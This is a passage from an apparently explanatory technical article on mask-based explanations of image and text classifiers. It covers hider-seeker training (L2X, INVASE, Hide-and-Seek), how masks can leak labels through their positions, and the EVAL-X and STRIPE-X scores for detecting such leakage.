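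*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) instead excludes impossible combinations of feature values. Suppose a model approves applicants who have a job and are over 16, and everyone with a job is over 16. The strict definition requires both features in the explanation, but among real applicants, having a job is enough. Cooper and Amgoud show that ignoring such constraints can produce a very large number of redundant explanations.

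This approach has the same drawback as conditional draws. If one input is an exact copy of another that the model reads, the copy also counts as a sufficient reason, although the model ignores it. For photographs, nobody can write the constraints down, so a second model would have to recognise realistic pictures. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that, for many kinds of model and explanation, explaining the classifier is then as hard as interpreting that second model.

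Using *δ*-sufficient sets also reduces the influence of rare inputs, as long as the random fillings are realistic. Wäldchen and colleagues draw every feature independently and uniformly, which would fill the hidden part of a photograph with noise. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) describes an alternative that draws from the data distribution but finds its sets with a heuristic.

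The strict definition suits security best, because an attacker can submit inputs that would never occur otherwise. For a user who wants to know which parts of an ordinary photograph a network used, realistic fillings matter more than a proof that covers every possible filling.

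## Training one network to hide and another to classify

All the searches described so far start from scratch with each new input, which can take hundreds or thousands of runs of the classifier. A *hider* avoids this by using a neural network that takes an input and returns a mask. Training adjusts the network's weights, not the values of one mask, so that its masks do well across many inputs. The trained hider then produces a mask for each new input in a single pass.

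This saves time only when the user needs many explanations. One round of training on 250,000 pictures takes about as many steps as separate 300-step searches on 833 pictures, so training is worthwhile for video or for auditing a whole collection, but not for a handful of predictions.

The *seeker* is the network that classifies the masked input. In some designs, it is the classifier the user wants to explain, with its weights frozen. In others, it is a new network trained along with the hider, and the masks explain that new network.

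### A hider for a frozen classifier

Dabkowski and Gal, who defined the smallest sufficient and smallest destroying regions, trained a hider to find one region that serves as both. For a mask *m*, the hider minimises

*λ*₁ · roughness(*m*) + *λ*₂ · average(*m*) − log *f*(only the region visible) + *λ*₃ · *f*(only the region hidden)^*λ*₄

The first two terms favour smooth, small regions. The third favours regions that preserve the score, and the fourth favours regions whose removal drives it towards zero. With *λ*₃ = 5 and *λ*₄ = 0.3, the objective falls by 0.63 when the score after removal drops from 0.01 to 0.001. Without the exponent *λ*₄, the objective would fall by only 0.045, so training would do little to make the hider remove the last traces of an object.

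The hider receives a picture and the name of a class. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class, the hider learned to ignore the name and mark the dominant object. They therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and, in those cases, penalized only the size of the mask. An empty mask minimizes this penalty, so the hider has to detect whether the named class is in the picture.

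Dabkowski and Gal also varied what replaced the hidden pixels, so that the hider couldn't tailor its masks to one kind of filling. Half the time they used a strong blur, and otherwise a random colour with noise. The hider could still learn to produce specks that fool the classifier, but they argue that this is harder than in a search for a single mask, because the hider's structure makes some patterns much more likely than others.

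Dabkowski and Gal's hider processes over 100 pictures per second. When the classifier was GoogLeNet, the box around the hider's mask missed the object in 36.9% of pictures, compared with 43.1% for the single-picture masks of Fong and Vedaldi and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre. One of the paper's reviewers reasonably objected that such tests measure saliency "only indirectly". A hider would also do well if it had learned to outline objects regardless of which parts of the picture the classifier used. This hider could have learned to do this, because Dabkowski and Gal built it on a ResNet-50 that could already recognise the same classes.

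Two of Dabkowski and Gal's observations suggest that the classifier did influence the masks. A hider trained for AlexNet, an older and weaker network, marked larger regions than hiders trained for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. And on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, a hider that started from random weights also produced clear masks, so pretrained weights aren't essential. Neither observation rules out that the hider's own biases also shape the masks, as Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge.

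### One mask per class

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a hider, called the Explainer, that returns a separate mask for every class in one pass. During training, they merge the masks for classes in the picture into one mask and the masks for other classes into another. The classifier should recognise the right classes from the region the first merged mask selects, and be as uncertain as possible when that region is hidden. The second merged mask counts only towards the penalties on size and roughness, so the masks for absent classes shrink.

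The program takes the classes in the picture from the labels, not from the classifier's predictions. Stalder and colleagues chose this so that the hider would also learn masks for objects that the classifier misses. But it trains the hider on the classes the classifier should predict, which could make a flawed classifier look more sensible than it is. They assume the classifier makes few mistakes on its training pictures.

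One experiment tested whether the masks were specific to a class by masking pictures of cats with the cat mask and then with the dog mask, and recording the probability of "cat". The classifier, VGG-16 adapted to 20 classes of everyday objects, gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8% on the unmasked pictures.

| Source of the masks | "Cat" with the cat mask | "Cat" with the dog mask |
|---|---|---|
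| Explainer | 60.6% | 6.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7% | 9.0% |
| RISE | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's objective | 72.6% | 59.2% |

The Explainer separates the two classes best. However, 6.3% is close to the 5% that each class would get if the classifier spread its probability evenly over 20 classes, as one would expect for a nearly blank picture. So the result may mean only that the dog mask is almost empty when the picture shows a cat, which the training objective directly rewards.

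Stalder and colleagues also compared the masks with outlines of the objects. On COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, the Explainer's masks for VGG-16 agreed with the outlines on 69.9% of the pixels. This was higher than any other method tested, but slightly lower than the 70.4% that an empty mask would have scored.

I find one of their examples more convincing than these scores. The mask for "train" included the tracks, which appear in most training photographs of trains, and the rival methods marked the tracks too. Some of those methods use no hider, so the tracks are unlikely to be an artifact of the Explainer. Other results do seem to reflect problems with the hider. On COCO, it trained less well for ResNet-50 than for VGG-16, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate, so a poor mask may be weak evidence about the classifier.

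### What a single pass gives up

A hider has to generalise from its training inputs, so it can do worse on a particular input than a search run for that input alone. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures this for a network that predicts how important each word is in one pass. Hiding the words the network ranked highest changed the output more than hiding the words KernelSHAP chose with 200 samples, but less than hiding those it chose with 2,000 or 8,000.

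*GRAIL* (2026) reports that, on artificial signals, a one-pass explainer learned where the informative stretch was but didn't become more faithful to the classifier. The researchers first suspected that this was because they had filled the hidden stretches differently in training and testing. Using the same filling for both changed the faithfulness score by only −0.012 on one data set and +0.011 on another, so they withdrew that explanation. The same design succeeded on real heart recordings, where regenerating the main spike of a heartbeat changes the classifier's decision in a repeatable way that the explainer can learn. On the artificial signals, the classifier's response was close to noise.

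### Training the seeker as well

A frozen classifier may suffer from missingness bias, but a new seeker that trains on masked inputs doesn't have this problem.

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced such a design, called L2X. The user chooses a number *k*, and the hider is trained to select the *k* features with the highest *mutual information* with the original model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Calculating it here would require the correct class probabilities for any set of visible features. These are unknown, so the seeker estimates them.

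Errors in the estimate can only lower the average log probability. If the correct probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, a seeker that gives exactly these numbers has an average log probability of 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2 = −0.50. One that answers 0.5 and 0.5 has −0.69. The seeker's average, plus a constant, is therefore a lower limit on the mutual information, and training both networks to raise it pushes up that limit:

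1. The hider gives every feature a weight.
2. The program makes *k* random draws in which features with larger weights are more likely to win. For each feature, it keeps the highest value from any draw.
3. It multiplies the input by these values, which brings the unselected features close to zero.
4. The seeker classifies the result. Training adjusts both networks so that its probabilities match the original model's probabilities for the whole input.
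5. After training, the explanation is the *k* features with the largest weights.

A hard choice between features has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so step 2 uses a softened choice called the *Gumbel-softmax*. It adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights, divides by a "temperature" and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. If two features differ by 0.3 after the noise, their shares are 0.57 and 0.43 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the temperature used in L2X, they are 0.95 and 0.05, which is nearly a hard choice but still has slopes for gradient descent to follow.

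Chen and colleagues then gave the masked inputs to the original model, not the new seeker. For a classifier of film reviews, ten words from each review were enough to reproduce 90.8% of its decisions. For a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, four of each image's 49 patches reproduced 95.8% of decisions. They also showed the ten words to people, whose judgement of the review agreed with the model's 84.4% of the time. Each test has two classes, so guessing would give about 50%. L2X also produced 10,000 explanations faster than LIME and KernelSHAP did, even counting its training time.

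The fixed *k* is a drawback because some reviews need more words than others. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary by input. Covert and colleagues describe its objective as the seeker's loss plus a penalty for each visible feature. The hider produces a probability for each feature, the program draws a hard mask from these probabilities, and the hider learns by trial and error from the resulting loss.

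This signal is noisy because some inputs are hard to classify with any mask. INVASE therefore subtracts the loss of a third network, the baseline, which sees the whole input. Suppose the seeker's loss is 1.0 on a hard input and 0.4 on an easy one, while the baseline's losses are 0.9 and 0.1. The differences are 0.1 and 0.3, so the mask on the hard input added less to the loss, even though the seeker's loss was higher there. Even so, Ellinson and colleagues note that trial and error makes INVASE slow to train.

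*Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that L2X and INVASE fit the same statistical model, in which a hider selects features, zeros replace the rest, and a seeker predicts the output. For a user, the two methods differ mainly in what the seeker learns to predict.

### Which classifier the mask explains

| Design | Seeker | What the seeker learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal | The original classifier, frozen | Nothing new |
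| Stalder and colleagues | The original classifier, frozen | Nothing new |
| L2X | A new network | The original model's output |
| INVASE | A new network | The true labels |
| Tagaris and Stafylopatis | A network that trains with the hider | The true labels |

Covert and colleagues call L2X's classifying network a surrogate for the original model, but treat INVASE's as the model being explained. No original classifier influences INVASE's masks, since even its baseline network serves mainly to reduce noise.

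Suppose an auditor tries to explain the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, and trains a hider and a new seeker on the same labelled pictures. The seeker may learn to recognise horses by their legs, and the masks will then show legs. The masks would be correct for the seeker but would not reveal that the original classifier relies on the tag.

Matching the original model's outputs, as L2X does, gives some protection. On a picture of a car with the tag, the seeker has to answer "horse" without any legs to go on. But if the training pictures include no such car, legs and tags may predict the original model's output equally well, and the mask can show either. Running the original model on the masked pictures, as Chen and colleagues did, would reveal the problem if that model couldn't recognize a horse from the legs alone.

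None of this is a problem if the seeker is the network that people will use. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a network that outputs both a class and a sufficient set. The network then classifies the input again with everything outside the set replaced, and it is trained to make the second answer close to the first. The replacement can be a fixed value, a random draw or the most damaging values an adversarial search can find. In *From Attribution to Action* (2025), the classifier trains alone for 200 iterations, then alternates with a hider for 100 more. Tagaris and Stafylopatis also set out to build a classifier that explains itself.

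### The definitions in Hide-and-Seek (2020)

Tagaris and Stafylopatis first call a model interpretable if it can produce explanations that people understand. They then replace this with something they can count:

- *Interpretability*, *I*, is the share of the input that the mask hides.
- *Fidelity*, *F*, is the accuracy of the seeker on masked inputs divided by the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on whole inputs. If masking lowers accuracy from 60% to 50%, *F* is 50/60, or 83.3%.
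- The *fidelity-to-interpretability ratio* is *F*/(*F* + *I*). A value of 0.5 means that the two are equal.
- The *fidelity-interpretability index* is the product *F* · *I*.

Their example is the sentence "Although the food wasn't bad, we didn't have a good time." A model that leaves only "didn't" and "good" visible hides 9 of the 11 words, so its interpretability is 81.8%. By the same definition, a model that showed only "good" would be more interpretable, at 90.9%, although a reader would think the review was favourable.

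"Fidelity" is also a confusing name, because it compares accuracies, not decisions. Two networks can each be right about 90% of pictures and still disagree on 20% of them. Of the two combined measures, the ratio is 0.5 even if both parts are 0.1, and Tagaris and Stafylopatis warn against using it to compare models. They use the product instead, but a useless model can score well on it. In a task with two equally common classes and a baseline accuracy of 90%, a model that hides everything and guesses has a fidelity and a product of 0.56. A model that keeps 95% of the baseline accuracy with half the input hidden has a product of only 0.48.

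### The loss and the hard mask

The hider is a *convolutional autoencoder*, a network that compresses the picture and expands the result into a grid of the same size. After a threshold turns each value into 0 or 1, the program multiplies the picture by the mask, so hidden pixels become zero. The seeker can be any ordinary image classifier. Both networks train on one loss:

*J* = *α* · *J*(classification) + (1 − *α*) · *J*(mask)

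The first term is the cross-entropy, −Σ *y* log *ŷ*, where *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability the seeker gives each class. The paper omits the minus sign, which must be a misprint, because minimising the term as printed would train the seeker to give the correct class a low probability. The second term is the number of visible pixels.

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, but the right value depends on how one measures the mask. Suppose that showing 39 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture lowers the cross-entropy from 2.30, the value for a uniform guess among ten classes, to 0.50. If the mask is measured by the number of visible pixels, showing them lowers the total loss only if *α* · 1.80 exceeds (1 − *α*) · 39, which requires an *α* above 0.956. If it is measured by the share of pixels that are visible, 39/1,024, any *α* above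 0.021 is enough. Tagaris and Stafylopatis report that several measures worked, including the plain sum. They also lower *α* to a very small value during training, which suits a share much better than a sum.

The threshold can be hard or random. A hard threshold shows a pixel if the hider's value for it is above a fixed limit. A random threshold treats the value as a probability, so a pixel with 0.7 is visible 70% of the time. Neither has a usable slope, since a small change in the value usually leaves the pixel as it was. The paper compares ways around this for the random threshold:

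- The *straight-through* method ignores the threshold when computing slopes. One version keeps the slope of the *sigmoid*, the S-shaped function that squeezes the hider's raw output *h* into a value *σ* between 0 and 1. That slope is *σ*(1 − *σ*), which is 0.25 at 0.5 but only 0.05 at 0.95, so training hardly moves pixels that are almost decided. The other version ignores the sigmoid too and treats every slope as 1.
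- *Slope annealing* makes the sigmoid steeper as training goes on, until it resembles a hard step. For a raw output of 0.5, the value is 0.62 at first and 0.99 once the slope is ten times as steep. (The printed formula multiplies the sigmoid's result by the slope, but only multiplying its input has this effect.)
- *REINFORCE* does not send slopes back through the threshold. It estimates the slope for each pixel as (*J* − baseline) · (*H* − *σ*), where *H* is the 0 or 1 that the pixel received. If a pixel with *σ* = 0.7 was visible and the loss was 0.4 above the baseline, the estimate is 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.12, and training makes the pixel less likely to be visible. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, because all 1,024 pixels share the same loss.

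Tagaris and Stafylopatis trained ten pairs of networks from scratch with each method on CIFAR-10. They called a pair optimal if it kept at least 90% of the baseline accuracy and hid at least 90% of the pixels. Straight-through produced four optimal pairs with the sigmoid's slope and one without it. Slope annealing produced two at its best setting, and REINFORCE produced none. With only ten runs each, the difference between four and one could easily be luck.

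### The falling weight and the collapses

With a small fixed *α* and a hard threshold, the hider sometimes settled on hiding the same pixels in every picture. Such a mask can't explain an individual prediction. Tagaris and Stafylopatis solved this by changing *α* during training:

1. Start with *α* = 1, so that only classification counts.
2. Keep a list of the last 100 classification losses.
3. When none of them differs from their average by more than about 10%, lower *α* a little. The hider then hides more, and classification becomes harder for a while.
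4. Wait for the loss to settle and repeat, until *α* is very small.

The seeker thus learns to classify before the hider removes much of the input. The identical masks disappeared and training became faster. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson and colleagues, 2026) later used a similar schedule.

Some pairs still *collapsed*, which means that the hider masked everything or nothing. For pairs trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the paper counts a collapse when either fidelity or the share hidden is below 20%:

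| Threshold | Collapsed | Average fidelity of the rest | Average share hidden by the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 3 of 10 | 86% | 80% |
| Random | 2 of 10 | 88% | 65% |

The random threshold favoured accuracy and the hard one favoured hiding. Tagaris and Stafylopatis suggest that a random mask makes training steadier, because a small change in the hider changes only the probability that a pixel is visible. With a hard threshold, the same change can switch many pixels at once. (The paper also gives an average product of 0.82 for the random threshold. That can't be right, because the product can't average more than 0.65 if the share hidden averages 0.65 and fidelity never exceeds 1.)

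They also tried training one or both networks separately beforehand. When only the hider was trained first, to reproduce pictures in grey, four of ten pairs were optimal. Each of the other three arrangements, including no prior training, produced one optimal pair. Training only the seeker first made the later joint training hardest, because what it had learned from whole pictures didn't carry over well to masked ones. So even a seeker that starts as a finished classifier has to change considerably and may end up relying on different evidence.

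### Results

These are the best pairs for each collection. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Collection | Fidelity | Share hidden | Pixels left visible | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.83% | 98.46% | 12 of 784 | 0.973 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.54% | 98.67% | 10 of 784 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.95% | 96.15% | 39 of 1,024 | 0.922 |
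| CIFAR-100 | 92.46% | 95.51% | 46 of 1,024 | 0.883 |

On the first two collections, no pair collapsed, and fidelity and the share hidden both averaged about 98%. Results on CIFAR-10 were less reliable. Tagaris and Stafylopatis write that about one model in three came near the optimum, with around 97% of the pixels hidden. Their detailed counts are lower. Seven of 40 pairs were optimal in the comparison of starting points, and another seven of 40 in the comparison of gradients. The best CIFAR-10 pair used slope annealing at a rate of 0.1, but the comparison of rates lists no optimal pair at that rate.

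### Whether the trade-off is small

Tagaris and Stafylopatis found almost no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on three of their four collections, and they conclude that researchers are misled when they assume, as they often do, that a network must give up one to gain the other. Their results do show that a seeker can classify small pictures from a few pixels if a hider that has seen the whole picture chooses them, but it is harder to justify calling this interpretability.

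The share of the input hidden doesn't measure how well people understand the result. Thirty-nine pixels could form a patch of about 6 by 6 containing a bird's beak, or they could be scattered over the whole picture. Unlike the losses used with the frozen classifiers, this one has no penalty for roughness, so it doesn't favor the patch. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge reviews from the selected words, but Tagaris and Stafylopatis did not test their masks on people.

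The pictures are also tiny, at 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels, and each shows a single object. Most of the pixels in an MNIST digit are already black, so much of the hiding there changes nothing. Tagaris and Stafylopatis think the low resolution makes the results more impressive, because there are fewer pixels to spare. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10, but it also means the percentages won't carry over to larger pictures. Hiding 96.15% of a 224-by-224 photograph would leave about 1,900 pixels, which is enough to show a recognisable goldfinch.

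The loss of accuracy is uncertain too. The table shows the best pair for each collection, but on CIFAR-10 the pairs that didn't collapse lost an average of 12% to 14% of the baseline accuracy and hid far less. The paper's text and tables also give accuracy only as a ratio to the baseline. A fidelity of 95.95% could mean a fall from 95% to 91% or from 70% to 67%, and a weak baseline is easier to match.

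Most importantly, the paper doesn't test whether the masks show the pixels that matter for classification. Tagaris and Stafylopatis could have run the original classifier on the masked pictures, or hidden the chosen pixels and shown the rest. They could also have used artificial data in which they knew which pixels mattered. They suggest that a trained hider and seeker could reveal a watermark that identifies the class, but they did not try this. High accuracy on masked pictures shows that the seeker can recover the class from what the hider passes on, which includes the positions of the visible pixels as well as their colours.

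This is a practical concern because one of their CIFAR-10 pairs hid 99.78% of the pixels, leaving two or three per picture on average, and still kept 43% of the baseline accuracy. Guessing among ten classes would match that only if the baseline accuracy were as low as 23%. The colours of two or three pixels are very weak evidence of whether a picture shows a frog or a lorry, but a hider that has processed the whole picture can signal the class to the seeker through the positions of the pixels it leaves visible.

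## How the mask itself can give away the answer

*Leakage* occurs when the choice of which parts to leave visible reveals something about the class that the visible values don't. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) call this "encoding" and define it exactly in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*.

### Three coins

One example uses three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1. The label matches *a* 90% of the time when *c* is 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time when *c* is 0. A hider with access to all three coins shows only *a* when *c* is 1 and only *b* when *c* is 0, so *c* is never visible.

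Suppose a reader sees that *a* is 1 but doesn't know how the hider chose what to show. Half the time *c* is 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time the label copies *b*, and the probability is 0.5, so the average is 0.7. But this hider shows *a* only when *c* is 1, so a reader who knows the rule can raise the probability to 0.9. Both readers see the same value, so the increase comes entirely from the hider's choice to show *a*.

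In general, a rule for making masks leaks if, with a probability above zero, it shows a set *S* of parts with values *x_S* for which

P(label | *x_S*, and the rule chose *S*) ≠ P(label | *x_S*)

The mask leaks information about the label only if the visible values leave some doubt about whether the rule would choose *S*, and learning that it did changes the probabilities of the label. A rule that always shows *a* can't leak, because its choice is never in doubt. A rule that shows *a* and *c* when *c* is 1, and *b* and *c* otherwise, doesn't leak either. Its masks vary, but the reader always sees *c*, which determines the mask.

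Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, add a second requirement, that the choice must reveal nothing about the hidden *features*. They prove that a rule meets both requirements exactly when the probability of choosing a set depends only on the values in that set. Their example has two independent coins, and the label is their sum:

| Coins | What the mask shows | Label |
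|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | The first coin, a 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | The second coin, a 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The second coin, a 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each masked input occurs in only one row, so a seeker that has learned the table can recover the label and both coins, even though the masks hide five of the eight values.

The stricter requirement also rules out some harmless masks. If a rule uses a fourth coin toss, unrelated to the label, to choose between showing *a* and *b*, the mask reveals the result of that toss but nothing about the label. Puli and colleagues do not count this as leakage.

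Leakage matters because the reader may conclude that the hidden parts are irrelevant. Suppose the label copies its coin without error, *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. If *c* changes from 0 to 1, the label changes from 1 to 0 and the visible coin changes from *b* to *a*. The values of *a* and *b* stay the same, so the reader cannot see why the explanation changed.

### Positions, predictions and switches

Puli and colleagues describe three kinds of leakage. In position-based leakage, the location of the visible part encodes the answer. They imagine a program that explains a diagnosis by showing the patient's height when the full data point to pneumonia, and the patient's hair colour when the data point to a cold. Neither has any bearing on the lungs, but anyone who knows the rule can tell the diagnosis from which one is shown.

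Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* when they trained L2X on handwritten digits and let its hider show just one of the 784 pixels. The seeker still identified the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole picture. According to Puli and colleagues, pixels chosen this way can be black background, which looks the same in every digit. A classifier that had not trained with the hider got only 11.4% right from the same pixels, close to the 10% expected from guessing. In another hider-seeker pair in the study, the hider signalled some digits, including 1 and 7, by showing few pixels or none.

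Prediction-based leakage is harder to notice because the visible part looks like evidence. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a hider can infer from "not great" that the review is unfavourable and then show only "terrible", which suggests an unfavourable review more strongly when seen alone. Although "terrible" describes the day, the choice to show it reveals the reviewer's opinion of the film, because the hider would have shown a different word if the film had been good.

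In marginal leakage, the mask omits a part that decides which other parts matter, such as coin *c*. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal troponin level means heart scans are informative about the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A mask that shows the right scan but not the troponin level hides why that scan was relevant.

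Leakage can occur without a trained hider. Puli and colleagues construct a network with attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes. The third part of the input determines whether the highest weight falls on the first or second part. An explanation that shows only the part with the highest weight therefore leaks the third part, just as the coin hider leaks *c*.

### Why joint training rewards leakage

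When the hider and seeker train together, the hider can learn to encode the class in its choice of which parts to show, and the seeker can learn to decode it. The penalty on visible parts encourages this. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many parts as classes, the best masks for the training objective show at most one part. The hider can classify the input itself, then show only part 1 for class 1, part 2 for class 2, and so on. When the class is uncertain, different masks can encode different lists of class probabilities.

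They also prove that the best solution omits features such as troponin if each branch of a decision uses its own distinct set of features. Ellinson and colleagues drop the condition about distinct sets. They study any *switch feature*, a feature that matters only through the range its value falls in. Their loss is the error of the seeker's probabilities plus a penalty *λ* for each visible feature, and the program replaces every hidden feature with a fixed symbol. The proof constructs a pair that leaks and has a lower loss than the best honest pair. For the café whose profit depends on whether the temperature is at least 20 degrees, it runs as follows:

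1. Start with the best honest pair, whose seeker treats a blank only as a missing value. The temperature always matters and *λ* is small, so the hider shows it every day.
2. Change the hider so that it hides the temperature on warm days. Leave everything else as it was.
3. Change the seeker so that it treats a blank temperature as "warm". The honest hider never left the temperature blank, so the blank had no earlier meaning to lose.
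4. On cold days, the masks and predictions are the same as before, and so is the loss.
5. On warm days, the seeker still knows the range, and the exact temperature within the range makes no difference. Its predictions are just as good with one fewer visible feature, so the loss falls by *λ*.

The average loss therefore falls by *λ* times the share of warm days. If 60% of days are warm and *λ* is 0.01, it falls by 0.006. This reduction is small, but the leak achieves it without lowering accuracy. A zero marks a hidden value as well as a special symbol does, because a continuous measurement is almost never exactly zero.

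The pair gains most by hiding the feature when it falls in its most common range. A leaking pair can therefore miss the feature as often as that range occurs and still beat the honest pair. That is 60% of the time for the café, and 50% for a switch that is equally likely to be above or below zero.

Ellinson and colleagues note that this result shows only that such a code exists. Training may never find it, in which case the pair misses the feature less often, or may find a better code, in which case the pair misses it more often. In one version of their café, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on cold days, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warm days. Jethani and colleagues' proof applies to this version because the visible drinks already reveal whether the day is cold or warm, so the hider can omit the temperature every day. In practice, Ellinson and colleagues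 found that pairs prone to leakage often missed the switch at rates close to their bound.

The proof relies on the fixed symbol and on a seeker that trains with the hider. Masks made for a frozen classifier can still leak the answer to a person who knows how the hider works, because the definition concerns how the parts are chosen, not which network receives them.

### How much a mask can carry

The design of Tagaris and Stafylopatis makes leakage profitable, because it combines joint training with a fixed fill and a penalty on visible pixels. Their best CIFAR-10 pair left about 39 of 1,024 pixels visible. The number of ways to choose 39 pixels sets an upper limit on how much information the positions can carry:

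log₂ C(1024, 39) ≈ 235 bits

Identifying one of ten equally likely classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the positions could encode the answer about 70 times. Even a single visible pixel has 1,024 possible positions, which gives 10 bits, more than enough to identify the class. The pair that left only two or three pixels visible had at least 19 bits available.

Hidden pixels are set to zero, so the seeker can't tell them from visible black pixels. This hardly limits how well a mask can encode the answer in colour photographs, but it does in MNIST digits, which are mostly black.

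This estimate shows that leakage was possible in the 2020 design, not that it occurred. The hider might have used its 39 pixels on a beak and an eye. The falling weight also lets the seeker learn from real image content first, although the pair could still develop a code later. A simple test would be to train a new classifier on the masks alone, without any colours. High accuracy would show that the positions give away the class, although some of that information could come from masks that follow the object's outline rather than from a code.

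### Scores that detect leakage

Researchers often score masks by how well the label can be predicted from the masked input, which rewards leakage if the predictor learns how the mask encodes the label. Puli and colleagues set two standards for a score. It is a *weak* detector if it never gives its highest possible value to a mask-making rule that leaks, and a *strong* detector if it ranks every rule that doesn't leak above every rule that does.

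ROAR and FRESH fail both standards. Puli and colleagues analyse them as scores that measure how well a model can predict the label after the marked parts are removed. When the coin hider marks *a*, the label doesn't depend on the remaining coins, *b* and *c*. The same is true of *a* and *c* when it marks *b*. The remaining coins never help the model predict the label, so the leaking rule gets the best possible score.

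EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, trains a separate classifier on inputs with randomly hidden parts. Each part has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the input, so the classifier can't learn to infer the label from which parts are hidden. With enough training, it estimates P(label | *x_S*), the probability of the label given only the visible values. The score is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label.

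For the coin hider, the EVAL-X classifier gives the value of the visible coin a probability of 0.7, and that value is correct 90% of the time. The score is therefore 0.9 · log 0.7 + 0.1 · log 0.3, or −0.44. Showing *c* as well would raise the score to −0.33, the best possible, so EVAL-X detects that something is missing. Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector in general. It is not a strong detector, because the honest rule that always shows *c* scores −0.69, which is lower than the coin hider's score.

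This matters when the user limits how many parts a mask can show. If a mask may show only one coin, the leaking rule has the highest EVAL-X score, so training a hider to maximise that score would make it leak.

Puli and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − *α* · leakage

Here leakage is the mutual information between the label and the fact that the rule chose *S*, given the visible values. It is zero exactly when the rule doesn't leak. To estimate it, a program trains a model to guess from the visible values whether the rule would choose *S*, once with the label and once without, and compares the guesses. For the coin hider, the exact value is 0.10. With *α* = 20, the weight that Puli and colleagues used, the scores are:

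| Rule | Leaks | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and the coin that the label copies | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that the label copies | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always *a* | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A user can test a single rule without comparing it with others. A rule that doesn't leak can't have a STRIPE-X score below the score for predicting with nothing visible, which is log 0.5, or −0.69, for two equally common labels. Any lower score means the rule leaks. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough *α* pushes any leaking rule below this threshold, but how large depends on the rule. For the coin hider, an *α* of 2.5 is enough. A rule with the same EVAL-X score and a tenth of the leakage would need about 25, so it would pass the test at an *α* of 20.

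They also tested the scores on pictures made of four patches. The two patches on the left are coloured, and the two on the right show cats or dogs. If the colour is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. Higher scores are better:

| Rule | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
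| Position-based leak | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based leak | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal leak | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the leaking rules the same score as the best non-leaking rule. EVAL-X ranks those two above the non-leaking rule that always shows the lower animal, while STRIPE-X scores all three leaking rules below −0.69. But the marginal leak is not far below that threshold, and a penalty that should have been zero lowered the first rule's score by 0.04. When Puli and colleagues trained a hider, limited to one patch, against an EVAL-X-style classifier, the hider produced the marginal leak on every picture.

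EVAL-X has still exposed problems on real data. Jethani and colleagues trained pairs to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, using about equal numbers of affected and normal scans. L2X's seeker was right 75.0% of the time, but the EVAL-X classifier was right only 54.0% of the time from the same visible patches. For INVASE, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 52.3%. The same EVAL-X classifier reached 70.3% with masks from a pair designed not to leak, so a weak classifier is unlikely to explain these drops.

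Both scores depend on these extra models. Puli and colleagues describe an EVAL-X classifier that wrongly answers 1 when given only a certain meaningless feature, and 0 when given only a different one. A hider can then get a perfect score by showing whichever of the two produces the right answer. Random hiding during training prevents the hider and classifier from learning a code together, but the classifier can still make errors that a hider can exploit.

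### Words chosen by a language model

Language models can explain an answer by listing the words that mattered, and such a list is also a mask. Puli and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 on artificial film reviews. Each review described the day with one adjective and the film with another. A second sentence either ended the review or instructed the reader to swap the adjectives, so it determined which adjective applied to the film.

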